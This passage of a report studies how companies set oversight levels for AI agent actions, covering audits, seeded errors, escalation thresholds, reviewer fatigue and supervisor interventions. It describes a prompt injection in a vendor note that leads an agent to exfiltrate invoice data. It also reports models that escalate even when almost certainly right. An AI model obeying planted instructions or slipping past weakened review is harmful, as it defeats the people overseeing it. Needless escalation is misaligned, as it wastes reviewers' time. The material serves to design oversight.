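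A company can still calculate a range if it assumes a limit on how different the hidden cases could be, but that limit has to come from outside the records. Mansouri limits the ratio between the odds of a bad outcome in hidden cases and the odds in similar observed cases. If 1% of the actions that ran were harmful, and the odds of harm for blocked actions differ by at most a factor of ten, then between 0.1% and 9.2% of the blocked actions would have been harmful.

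Reviewers' verdicts are an unreliable substitute for the missing outcomes, because a score that matches them is only as accurate as the reviewers. Anthropic's hired testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

### Audits, seeded errors and replay

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the actions that ran without review, including those that nobody complained about. Both *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* and Srivastava say the risk score must not influence which actions are sampled. Auditors who check only high-scoring actions can't discover that low scores are wrong. Srivastava also wants part of the monitoring budget set aside for these audits, and considers the safety of an unmonitored part of the system unknown even when it has no reported problems.

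If 9,000 of the operations agent's actions run unreviewed in a year and the company audits 5% of them, it checks 450. If it finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.67%. That estimate is useful for refunds and emails, but if a mistake must happen less than once in 20,000 actions, 450 checks are far too few to confirm that it does.

The company also needs to check a sample of blocked actions, but letting a few of them run is reasonable only if they are easy to undo. It can replay the others in a sandbox, for example by running the blocked deletion on a copy of the database and checking whether anything that depends on the table stops working. A replay shows technical damage better than effects on people. An email in a sandbox reaches nobody, so someone still has to judge whether it would have misled the customer.

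Replays take time, so the choice of cases matters. Mansouri ranks hidden outcomes by how much revealing each one would narrow the range of possible risk, relative to the effort required. In tests on loan records with some known repayments concealed, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when outcomes were chosen at random. Estimating the overall error rate still requires a random sample.

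To test its reviewers, the company seeds the normal queue with wrong actions that can't take effect and counts how many the reviewers stop. Srivastava would give human oversight no credit without such a test at a realistic workload. The test should also measure how quickly reviewers respond, how often they stop correct actions, and whether they have the power to block anything. If an action has serious consequences, someone outside the team that runs the system must also take these measurements.

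In the calibrated graph for the operations agent, one person's approval counted as a tenfold reduction in risk, which means that person misses at most 10% of wrong actions. By the exact version of the rule of three, a reviewer could show this by catching all 29 errors in a test with 29 seeded errors. For two reviewers to count as a hundredfold reduction, at least one of them would have to catch each of 299 seeded errors. But if seeded errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may look harder than they normally do, and the test would then overstate how well they catch real errors.

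Forced tests also reduce the number of trials needed to show that a harm is rare. Srivastava splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the size of the harm. If the agent makes 299 proposals without a serious error, and the controls stop 299 forced errors in a sandbox, both probabilities are below 1%, each with 95% confidence. Their product is then below 0.01% with at least 90% confidence. This takes 598 trials instead of nearly 30,000, but it works only if the forced errors resemble the real ones.

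R-BED gives a worked example, with invented figures, of a team testing a control on a refund agent. In 25 forced attempts, no refund above the limit goes through, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7% (using a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher bound than the rule of three). The team had set a threshold of 10% before the test, so the claim that the control works remains unresolved, though a team that looked only at the results might have considered this a pass. The team then adds a server check outside the model, and an independent reviewer sees no failures in 60 attempts. This lowers the upper bound to 6%, which is enough for a restricted trial.

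### Nested categories and an honest score

Weather services also turn uncertain forecasts into a few warning levels, and they find out the next day whether they were right. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology designed a matrix whose levels a service can check against outcomes.

Their severity categories are nested, so each includes everything worse. In an example for heavy rain in Sydney, "moderate or worse" means more than 100 mm in 24 hours, "severe or worse" means more than 150 mm, and "extreme" means more than 200 mm. The forecaster estimates the probability of each, and each estimate selects one cell in its column:

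| Probability | Moderate or worse | Severe or worse | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely: 70% or more | Orange | Red | Red |
| Likely: 40% to 70% | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| Possible: 10% to 40% | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Unlikely: under 10% | None | None | None |

The service issues the highest of the three warnings. If the chance of moderate or worse rain is 66% and the other two probabilities are both in the "possible" range, the cells are yellow, yellow and orange, so the warning is orange. The rule is monotone because levels never fall going up a column or to the right along a row. Although it is a maximum rule, it doesn't require putting different signals on a common scale, because the matrix has already converted each probability into a warning level.

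Taggart and Wilke use two forecasts to show why the nesting matters. Forecast A gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. Forecast B gives moderate rain an 11% chance and the other two 0%. If the categories are treated separately, forecast A leads to no warning because each probability is below 10%, while forecast B leads to a yellow warning. Yet forecast A has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and a 9% chance of extreme rain.

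| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate categories | 9% | 9% | 9% | None |
| B, separate categories | 11% | 0% | 0% | Yellow |
| A, nested categories | 27% | 18% | 9% | Yellow |
| B, nested categories | 11% | 0% | 0% | Yellow |

Nesting the categories adds together the chances that were split between them, so forecast A now gets its warning. The two forecasts still get the same yellow warning, although A is clearly more dangerous, because yellow covers a range of risks.

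The score compares each forecast with every probability boundary, in this case 10%, 40% and 70%. At a boundary p, a forecast above p gets a penalty of p if the event doesn't happen, and a forecast below p gets a penalty of 1 − p if it does. Otherwise the penalty is zero. Lower totals are better. Suppose 136 mm of rain falls after the forecast that led to the orange warning. Moderate rain was forecast as "likely" and happened, so the only penalty is 0.3, for being below the 70% boundary. The two worse levels of rain were forecast as "possible" and didn't happen, so each adds 0.1 for being above the 10% boundary, and the total is 0.5. A forecaster who had called all three levels unlikely would score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8.

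Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or playing down a risk. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected penalty at a boundary at p is p(1 − q) for choosing the high side and (1 − p)q for choosing the low side. The first minus the second is p − q, so the high side has the lower expected penalty exactly when q is above p. Honest forecasts also minimize any weighted total of these penalties across the boundaries, so a service can give more weight to the decisions that matter most.

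Taggart and Wilke tested this on a million simulated days of heat forecasts. A forecaster who reported honest estimates had an average score of 0.0658, where lower is better. Two others with the same information did slightly worse. One who warned too readily scored 0.0689, and one who warned too rarely scored 0.0693. An honest forecaster with less information scored 0.1882. For real forecasts of heavy rain from a 2023 cyclone, the ranking of forecasting systems sometimes depended on the weights, so a service should fix the weights before it sees any results.

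### Using the method for agent actions

A company could define nested categories, such as losses of at least $100, $10,000 and $100,000, and replace the warning colours with oversight levels. Harms without a dollar value, such as customer data leaving the company, could have categories too, as long as auditors can tell whether they happened. These categories would distinguish a small chance of a ruinous loss from a large chance of a minor one, which expected loss does not.

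The probability boundaries would have to be much lower than for rain. The table deletion has a 1% chance of losing $200,000, which someone using the Sydney matrix would class as unlikely and ignore. The company would also need calibrated estimates at these low probabilities, and the studies of agents' confidence give little reason to expect them from the agent. Rates from logs and forced tests are a better starting point.

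Outcomes are the hardest requirement to meet. A weather service can score every forecast because rain falls whether or not anyone issues a warning. When a reviewer stops a deletion, the company never sees the result it needs to score the risk estimate, so it has to rely on random audits and replays. Very low boundaries make scoring harder still. At a boundary of 0.005%, the penalty is 0.00005 for a false alarm and almost 1 for a miss, so one missed disaster counts as much as nearly 20,000 false alarms. Two systems could have almost the same score for years until one of them misses a disaster.

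## Setting thresholds from the cost of errors and the limits of reviewers' attention

Even with good estimates of expected loss, a company has to decide how large that loss must be to justify a person's time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say why they chose the numbers in their approval systems, and a calibrated risk graph requires someone to choose a tolerable loss. A company can also set the thresholds between oversight levels by comparing the cost of each level with the harm it prevents.

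### Where one level becomes cheaper than the next

Let c(k) be the cost of applying oversight level k to one action. It includes reviewers' time, the delay, and the harm done when reviewers stop a correct action. Let m(k) be the share of the harm that still gets through at that level, and let L be the action's expected loss with no oversight. The best level is the one with the lowest total:

total cost = c(k) + m(k) × L

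Setting the totals for two adjacent levels equal and solving for L gives the boundary between them:

boundary = (c(k+1) − c(k)) ÷ (m(k) − m(k+1))

This is the added cost of the stricter level divided by the extra share of harm it stops. With invented values for the operations agent's company, the boundaries are:

| Level | Cost per action | Share of harm let through | Boundary with the level below |
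|---|---|---|---|
| 0: run and log | $0 | 100% | – |
| 1: notify, time to cancel | $0.20 | 50% | $0.20 ÷ 0.50 = $0.40 |
| 2: one approval | $3 | 10% | $2.80 ÷ 0.40 = $7 |
| 3: two approvals | $30 | 2% | $27 ÷ 0.08 = $337.50 |

The agent's four actions then fall into four different levels:

| Action | Expected loss | Total at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
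| A: read a log | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.21 | $3.00 | $30.00 | 0 |
| B: email a customer | $1 | $1.00 | $0.70 | $3.10 | $30.02 | 1 |
| C: refund $400 | $12 | $12.00 | $6.20 | $4.20 | $30.24 | 2 |
| D: delete a production table | $2,000 | $2,000.00 | $1,000.20 | $203.00 | $70.00 | 3 |

The cheapest level of oversight may still leave too much risk. With two approvals, the deletion has an expected loss of $40, four times the $10 limit the company used to calibrate its risk graph. Backing up the table first would cut the loss to $800 and the expected loss to $8. Under the risk graph, the backed-up deletion could run at level 0 because $8 is within the limit. The cost comparison assigns it one approval, because the total cost with one approval is $3.80, slightly less than the $4.20 at level 1.

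A level can also be useless. If notifications stopped only 5% of the harm, level 1 would become cheaper than level 0 at $4, but level 2 would already be cheaper than level 1 at $3.29. Level 1 would then never be the cheapest choice, so actions should go straight from level 0 to level 2 at $3.33. A company should therefore check that its boundaries rise from each level to the next.

### Unreliable reviewers and models that set their own threshold

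DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the boundary for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. An agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below

1 − cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error

For a $400 refund and a $3 review, the threshold is 99.25%. The paper proves that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated, and that a constant bias in the probabilities raises that cost.

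*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an unreliable reviewer. When an agent has finished its work and only has to decide whether to escalate, the reviewer's chance of ending up with the right result replaces the "1" in the formula. The refund has a 3% chance of being wrong. If a reviewer stops 90% of such errors, a 0.3% chance remains, so the threshold is 99.7% − 0.75% = 98.95%. The agent's 97% chance of being right is below that, so it should escalate. If the reviewer stopped only 17% of the errors, the threshold would fall to about 96.8% and the refund should go ahead without approval. The agent should therefore escalate less when the reviewer is poor, because the company would be paying for a check that prevents few errors.

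Language models do not reliably find such thresholds on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the likely accuracy of a prediction and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, while two models tended to escalate even at the highest accuracies. Neither size nor model family explained the differences.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which means it should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The share of correct escalation decisions barely moved, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Training the model to write out the cost calculation raised it to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy of its predictions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the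 tasks were predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Still, a program can calculate the threshold exactly, so there is little reason to leave that to a model.

### Harms without a price and losses too large to average

Managers who can't put a dollar figure on a privacy breach can work out what their existing rules imply it costs. Suppose one rule requires a person to approve every message that sends customer data outside the company, and one such message in 1,000 is wrong. If the boundary for one-person approval is an expected loss of $7, the rule implies that a wrong message costs at least $7 ÷ 0.001 = $7,000. Suppose another rule lets the agent run unwatched where a similar breach is just as likely. If the boundary for unwatched actions is $0.40, that rule implies a loss below $400, so at least one of the rules doesn't reflect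 what the managers think a breach costs.

Expected loss also gives no extra weight to losses that would ruin a company. One correction is to add that weight, for example by counting every dollar above $50,000 three times. A $200,000 loss then counts as $500,000. With an error probability of 0.1%, the weighted expected loss is $500 instead of $200, and the action needs two approvals instead of one.

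Weighting doesn't help when the probability is a guess. Under the boundaries above, an action that could lose $200,000 may run at level 0 if its probability of error is below 0.0002%, but confirming a probability that low would take about 1.5 million harmless runs. The company could avoid this problem with a fixed rule that requires two approvals for any action that could lose more than $100,000, whatever the estimated likelihood. If the agent proposes 50 such actions a year, the rule costs at most $1,500. The fixed rule works as a veto, so the combined rule stays monotone. But each new fixed rule sends reviewers more requests, and the calculation so far assumes that this doesn't affect how well they review.

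### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. Turan labelled 125 actions by a programming agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately hard. They included 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as a deletion command hidden by encoding. Another 12 looked alarming but were harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, a language model scored the rest, and any action that reached a threshold went to a person. Mistakes had unequal costs:

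| Correct label | Cost if it runs unreviewed | Cost if it goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If an action is either safe or one to block, these costs justify a review once the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. If it is either safe or in need of approval, the threshold is about 17%. Running all 125 actions without review would cost an average of 14.5 per action, and reviewing them all would cost 0.58. The lowest-cost threshold for the scores therefore escalated almost everything, and catching every dangerous action required escalating nearly all the safe ones too. This result is due as much to the test set as to the scores, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. Turan notes that the cost of 50 is a chosen value and that a lower one would shift the result.

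The labels treated as correct were Turan's own judgements. To see how contestable they were, Turan had three AI personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict on compliance) label the same actions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement). Pairwise kappa was 0.71 between the cautious and compliance personas, 0.47 between the pragmatic and compliance personas, and 0.42 between the pragmatic and cautious personas. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

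The 0.52 figure shows how far attitude to risk alone can change a label. It is not an estimate of how much human reviewers would disagree, because personas that differ in this way are bound to disagree. A company can settle much of this kind of disagreement in advance by agreeing on the costs of errors, which leaves reviewers to judge what an action will do.

Turan then simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of reviews:

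reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches its review capacity. After that, its chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
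|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at all three capacities, because each safe action tires the reviewer before the next dangerous one arrives. The best shares to escalate are still high, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five dangerous actions, and a dangerous action that skips review always runs.

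Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and the formula largely produces the result by itself. With a capacity of 25 and 125 actions to review, the reviewer works at 20% reliability for about half the list. Full review could be the best policy again if reliability declined less sharply, the list were shorter, or fewer of the actions were safe. The simulation therefore doesn't justify aiming for 64%, though it does give a company reason to measure how its own reviewers perform late in a shift.

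### What happens to real reviewers

People hired by Anthropic to test Claude Code refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, far fewer than Turan's perfect reviewer would. If level 2 were the only alternative to level 0, a $3 approval would be worthwhile when the expected harm exceeded $3.33 with a reviewer who stops 90% of the harm, about $18 with one who stops 17%, and $60 with one who stops 5%. The decline in refusals may not be due only to fatigue, because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

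The same study suggests that human review adds little after a good automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. When an action has already passed a classifier, m(k) should be the reviewer's miss rate on the dangerous actions the classifier missed, which can be much higher than the reviewer's overall miss rate.

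In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though Anthropic earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans are wrong more often. Anthropic published the 97% figure when it was replacing these prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts work badly.

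Too many requests can also lead people to turn them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A strict policy can therefore move actions from level 2 to level 0 without anyone deciding that they are safe. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them immediately. Some people still pay attention after they stop approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved to something like level 1.

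Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they put less effort into comments. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period, and the typical submission did not get smaller, so neither general leniency nor easier work explains the change. Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habit under a growing workload. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they had learned that the agents' code was sound, and approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

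Medicine offers better measurements, because researchers know which cases were dangerous. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram readers whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites another with 197 radiologists. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, so they raised more false alarms later in the morning. In an approval step, more false alarms would mean more correct actions stopped, which raises c(k). Missed cancers correspond to a higher m(k).

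Tiredness and habit also need different remedies. A break helps a tired reviewer, but one who has approved 300 harmless requests in a row has learned to expect another, and will probably still expect it after a break. Removing unnecessary requests helps with both problems.

### Learning to defer to people with limited capacity

Researchers who study "learning to defer" train a system to choose between its own answer and a person's. The basic rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right. If the system applies this rule to each case separately, it can send every case to the best reviewer, who won't have time for them all.

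Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, instead assign a whole batch of cases at once. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps every analyst within their limit for the batch. In tests on bank account applications flagged as possible fraud, with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The limits apply to short periods such as a day, because a reviewer with a manageable monthly total can still be overwhelmed on a single day. However, the simulated analysts make errors at the same rate on their last case of the day as on their first.

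Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, models reviewers who warm up, peak and then tire. It tracks how many cases the person has handled and treats each case it hands them as making their later decisions less reliable. The results below are for simulated people classifying images. The score is accuracy averaged over every split of the work between the person and the AI.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
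|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

Allowing for fatigue adds less than one point when the reviewer is steady and five points when the reviewer tires fast. Mou and colleagues got closer to real behaviour by replaying the recorded answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Their system, which adapts to changes in a person's accuracy, beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same three people, nearly all the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. Feedback on recent answers added at most 0.36 points, but it mattered more when people departed from the usual pattern. A company may therefore gain a good deal just from learning when in a shift its reviewers usually get worse.

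These systems fit agent oversight only in part. In such a study, a classifier that may be just as good as the radiologist reads the scan when the radiologist is tired, whereas the alternative to a tired reviewer at level 0 is to trust the agent that proposed the deletion. The studies also leave out a third option, which is to wait until a reviewer is fresh, as most actions allow.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person's attention. An agent can look for missing information, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task while its question waits. They prove that no ranking calculated for each agent separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, its costs were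 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask. An agent that keeps searching can also withdraw its question, which saves the person some work without reducing oversight of any action. But their model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for limited time but not for loss of reliability.

### When live intervention helps

The formula treats a stopped error as a prevented loss. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how often stepping in rescues a task. In its simulated back office for an online shop, one AI agent handles refunds, orders, emails and stock. A second model, the supervisor, sees each irreversible action before it runs. Once per task, the supervisor may replace the pending action with another, and the agent then continues alone.

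They restored each task to the same point and ran it five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention. The net score averages this effect over all 87 tasks and subtracts five points for each interruption. Of those tasks, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisors didn't know which were which.

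| Supervisor | Effect on failing tasks | Interventions on succeeding tasks | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The supervisors stepped in on almost every failing task, but their interventions raised its chance of success by less than half. The timing and content of the interventions mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing tasks made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of redoing the pending action. The agent could then repeat its mistake at the later step where it mattered. When the same model saw the complete record and knew the task had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, compared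 with 30.6 live. A company that chooses a supervisor by how well it explains past incidents may therefore choose the wrong one.

An intervention can also do harm. In one of these after-the-fact corrections, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount, and the agent then failed all five times, though it had succeeded three times out of five with its original action. Needless interventions did almost no damage in the live test, where the agent usually finished the task anyway.

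The value of a supervisor also depends on how often tasks fail, and 71% failed in the test. If only 5% failed and needless interventions had no effect beyond the five-point penalty, GPT-6 Luna's net score would be about zero, because the penalties for its many interruptions would cancel out the gains from its few rescues. Gemini's would still be positive, at about 1.7 points per task. These rates are rough because only 25 tasks in the test succeeded. The supervisors were also AI models that had to propose a replacement, whereas a human reviewer can refuse and ask what is going on.

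### Moving the boundaries with the workload

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, fixed boundaries can't be right all day. Tired reviewers should handle fewer routine requests and check each other more often on serious ones. Suppose that late in a shift one approval lets through 40% of the harm instead of 10%, and two approvals let through 20% instead of 2%. If costs stay the same, the boundary for one approval rises from $7 to $2.80 ÷ 0.10 = $28, and the boundary for two approvals falls from $337.50 to $27 ÷ 0.20 = $135. The $400 refund now needs only a notification, while an action with an expected loss of $200 needs a second reviewer.

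A limit on the number of reviews raises the boundary even if reviewers never tire. Suppose the agent proposes 60 actions a day with expected losses between $7 and $337.50, and 20 of them are above $20. If one person can review 20 actions a day properly, the company can set the boundary at $20. In the formula, this is the same as raising the cost of a review from $3 to $8.20, because each review now takes time that another action needed. The company should pay at most $8.20 for one more review. If the other 40 actions have an average expected loss of $12, moving them from approval to notification lets through another $192 of expected harm a day.

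Some companies already work this way. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant booking service OpenTable, which sets escalation thresholds for its customer service agents and can adjust them when staffing is tight.

The danger is that $192 is only an estimate, and actions whose risk the system has underestimated are the most likely to fall below a raised boundary and go unreviewed. Busy periods may also be riskier than average. During an outage, engineers are short of time just when an agent is restarting servers and changing settings it rarely touches. A boundary that rises with the queue gives an action less oversight when reviewers are overloaded than it would get at a quiet time, whether the overload is accidental or deliberate.

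Raising the boundary also removes the evidence for lowering it again. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers to a person can't detect when that person has recovered, because it measures their accuracy only on the cases it defers. They suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. For an agent, random audits of actions below the boundary would show what the higher boundary now misses, and seeded errors would show whether the reviewers are alert again.

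When reviewers are overloaded, a company can try making the agent wait before it lets more actions run without review. A refund delayed until the next morning usually costs less than a wrong one. The company can also have reviewers approve a whole plan, then check automatically that each command stays within it. The fixed rules for catastrophic losses should stay the same however long the queue gets. If nobody is fit to review the deletion of a production table at midnight, the deletion can wait until someone is.

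## What happens to actions near a boundary between levels

With the cost figures for the invented operations agent, an action needs one person's approval when its expected loss is above $7. A refund with an expected loss of $6.90 triggers only a notification and goes through unless someone cancels it, while one at $7.10 waits for approval. Notification lets through half the harm and approval a tenth, so the $6.90 refund leaves $3.45 of expected harm and the $7.10 refund leaves only $0.71. An action with one approval doesn't leave as much expected harm as the $6.90 refund until its expected loss reaches $34.50.

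This jump costs the company very little. At exactly $7, both levels have a total cost of $3.70, and for either refund the wrong level would cost only four cents more than the right one. But a customer who receives a wrong refund doesn't benefit from the reviewer time the company saved. When the harm falls on people outside the company, they can reasonably object that 20 cents of expected loss determined how carefully the company checked.

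### Errors in the estimates

The company also has to work with estimates. Suppose half of them are too high and half too low, and the typical error is a factor of two, so about two-thirds fall between half and double the true value. If the errors are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the chance that an estimate lands above a boundary is:

chance = 1 − Φ(ln(boundary ÷ true loss) ÷ ln 2)

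Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. For a true expected loss of $5.60 and a boundary of $7, z is 0.32 and the chance is 37%.

Approval prevents 40 percentage points more of the harm than notification does, so choosing the wrong level costs $0.40 for every dollar by which the true loss differs from the $7 boundary.

| True expected loss | Right level | Chance of the wrong level | Cost when wrong | Average cost of the noise |
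|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | 1 | 16% | $1.40 | $0.22 |
| $5.60 | 1 | 37% | $0.56 | $0.21 |
| $8.75 | 2 | 37% | $0.70 | $0.26 |
| $14 | 2 | 16% | $2.80 | $0.44 |
| $28 | 2 | 2% | $8.40 | $0.19 |

Mistakes are most common right beside the boundary, but each one causes little loss there. Of these five actions, the one at twice the boundary has the highest average loss.

Noise also makes the system look arbitrary. If the agent proposes the $5.60 action twice and the system estimates its risk separately each time, the two proposals get different levels of oversight 47% of the time.

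### Small risks that add up

A hundred actions with an expected loss of $6 each have a total expected loss of $600. That is above the $337.50 boundary for two-person approval, but each action gets only a notification.

Reviewing the actions together is better than approving each one separately, which would cost $360 including the remaining harm, or using notification, which costs $320. If two people could check the whole batch for $30 and let 2% of the harm through, the total would be $42. Checking 100 refunds takes longer than checking one, but batch review would still be cheaper than notification if the check cost less than $308. It works best when the actions share a possible cause of error, such as a script with the wrong exchange rate.

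Broad permissions make this problem worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that session-wide permissions, such as the "always allow" option in Claude Code, replace many decisions with one made at the start. At that point, the user can't know what the total risk will be.

Sometimes an agent's steps together do something forbidden that no single step reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. Only the file's history shows that sending it is forbidden, and adding up the expected losses of the steps wouldn't reveal this.

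### Newborns near 1,500 grams

Hospitals have used cut-offs for long enough that researchers can measure their effects. The usual method, a regression discontinuity design, compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Babies who weigh 1,490 grams at birth should be much like those who weigh 1,510, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to the difference in care.

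American guidelines recommend intensive care for all babies under 1,500 grams. *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children* (Chyn, Gold and Hastings, 2019) summarises the first major study of this cutoff, from 2010. That study estimated that being just under 1,500 grams added about $4,000 in hospital costs and lowered the chance of dying within a year by one percentage point. At those rates, the extra care prevents one death for every $400,000 spent, which is a strong argument for raising the cutoff.

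Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, found that these estimates changed substantially when they left out the babies closest to the 1,500-gram line. Recorded weights cluster at round numbers, partly because some hospitals have less precise scales, and babies with round recorded weights tend to be in poorer health. A baby recorded at exactly 1,500 grams counts as above the line, so the cluster there makes the group without extra care look worse even if the care has no effect.

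Almond, Doyle and colleagues, who wrote the 2010 study, replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) that leaving out the babies closest to the line reduces the estimated returns to extra care, though these remain large. The effects were concentrated in "low-quality" hospitals.

Chyn and colleagues followed 2,726 Rhode Island children who had weighed between 1,300 and 1,700 grams at birth, excluding those within three grams of the line. Children just under the line later scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on school tests and were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college. By age 14, they had also received $66,997 less in social spending than children just above the line, who had received $145,486. These effects are surprisingly large for $4,000 of hospital care, and the researchers could measure each outcome for only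 some of the children. A study in Chile and Norway found a smaller gain in test scores, 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations.

The line also affects more than hospital care. One Rhode Island hospital routinely schedules follow-up appointments until adolescence for children born under 1,500 grams. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the line, so it can't show which change helped.

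### Defendants near a supervision cut-off

More oversight doesn't always help. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision*, Valentine and Picard (2023) studied two American jurisdictions that used a risk score to recommend how closely to supervise people awaiting trial. Low-intensity supervision meant check-ins after court hearings. Medium intensity added one meeting a month, and high intensity required three. Each pair of figures in the table gives the less supervised group first. The case counts include some people who were never released, but the outcome figures exclude them.

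| Levels compared | Cases | Received the stricter treatment | Made all court appearances | Avoided a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and low | 5,611 | 59.3%, 86.8% (any supervision) | 67.3%, 66.2% | 80.8%, 83.0% |
| Low and medium | 10,718 | 35.7%, 79.7% | 65.5%, 65.5% | 67.3%, 67.9% |
| Medium and high | 3,139 | 0.4%, 83.1% | 59.2%, 61.5% | 47.6%, 52.1% |

None of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. The risk score still distinguished lower-risk people from higher-risk people, as about 81% of those at the lowest cut-off avoided a new arrest, compared with about half at the highest. Similarly, a company's score could rank its agent's actions well even if the extra reviews it triggers bring no benefit.

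Valentine and Picard conclude that less supervision was as effective as more. The evidence is most convincing for low and medium intensity, where the sample was largest and the outcomes were nearly identical. Between medium and high, the group under stricter supervision did 4.5 points better at avoiding arrest, and the sample was too small to rule out a real benefit.

At the lowest cut-off, judges ordered supervision for 59.3% of the people for whom none was recommended, so the recommendation changed whether someone was supervised in only 27.5% of cases. If the 2.2-point difference in arrests were real and came entirely from those cases, supervision would have lowered their arrest rate by 2.2 ÷ 0.275 = 8 points. Frequent overrides can therefore make a useful level of oversight look less effective than it is.

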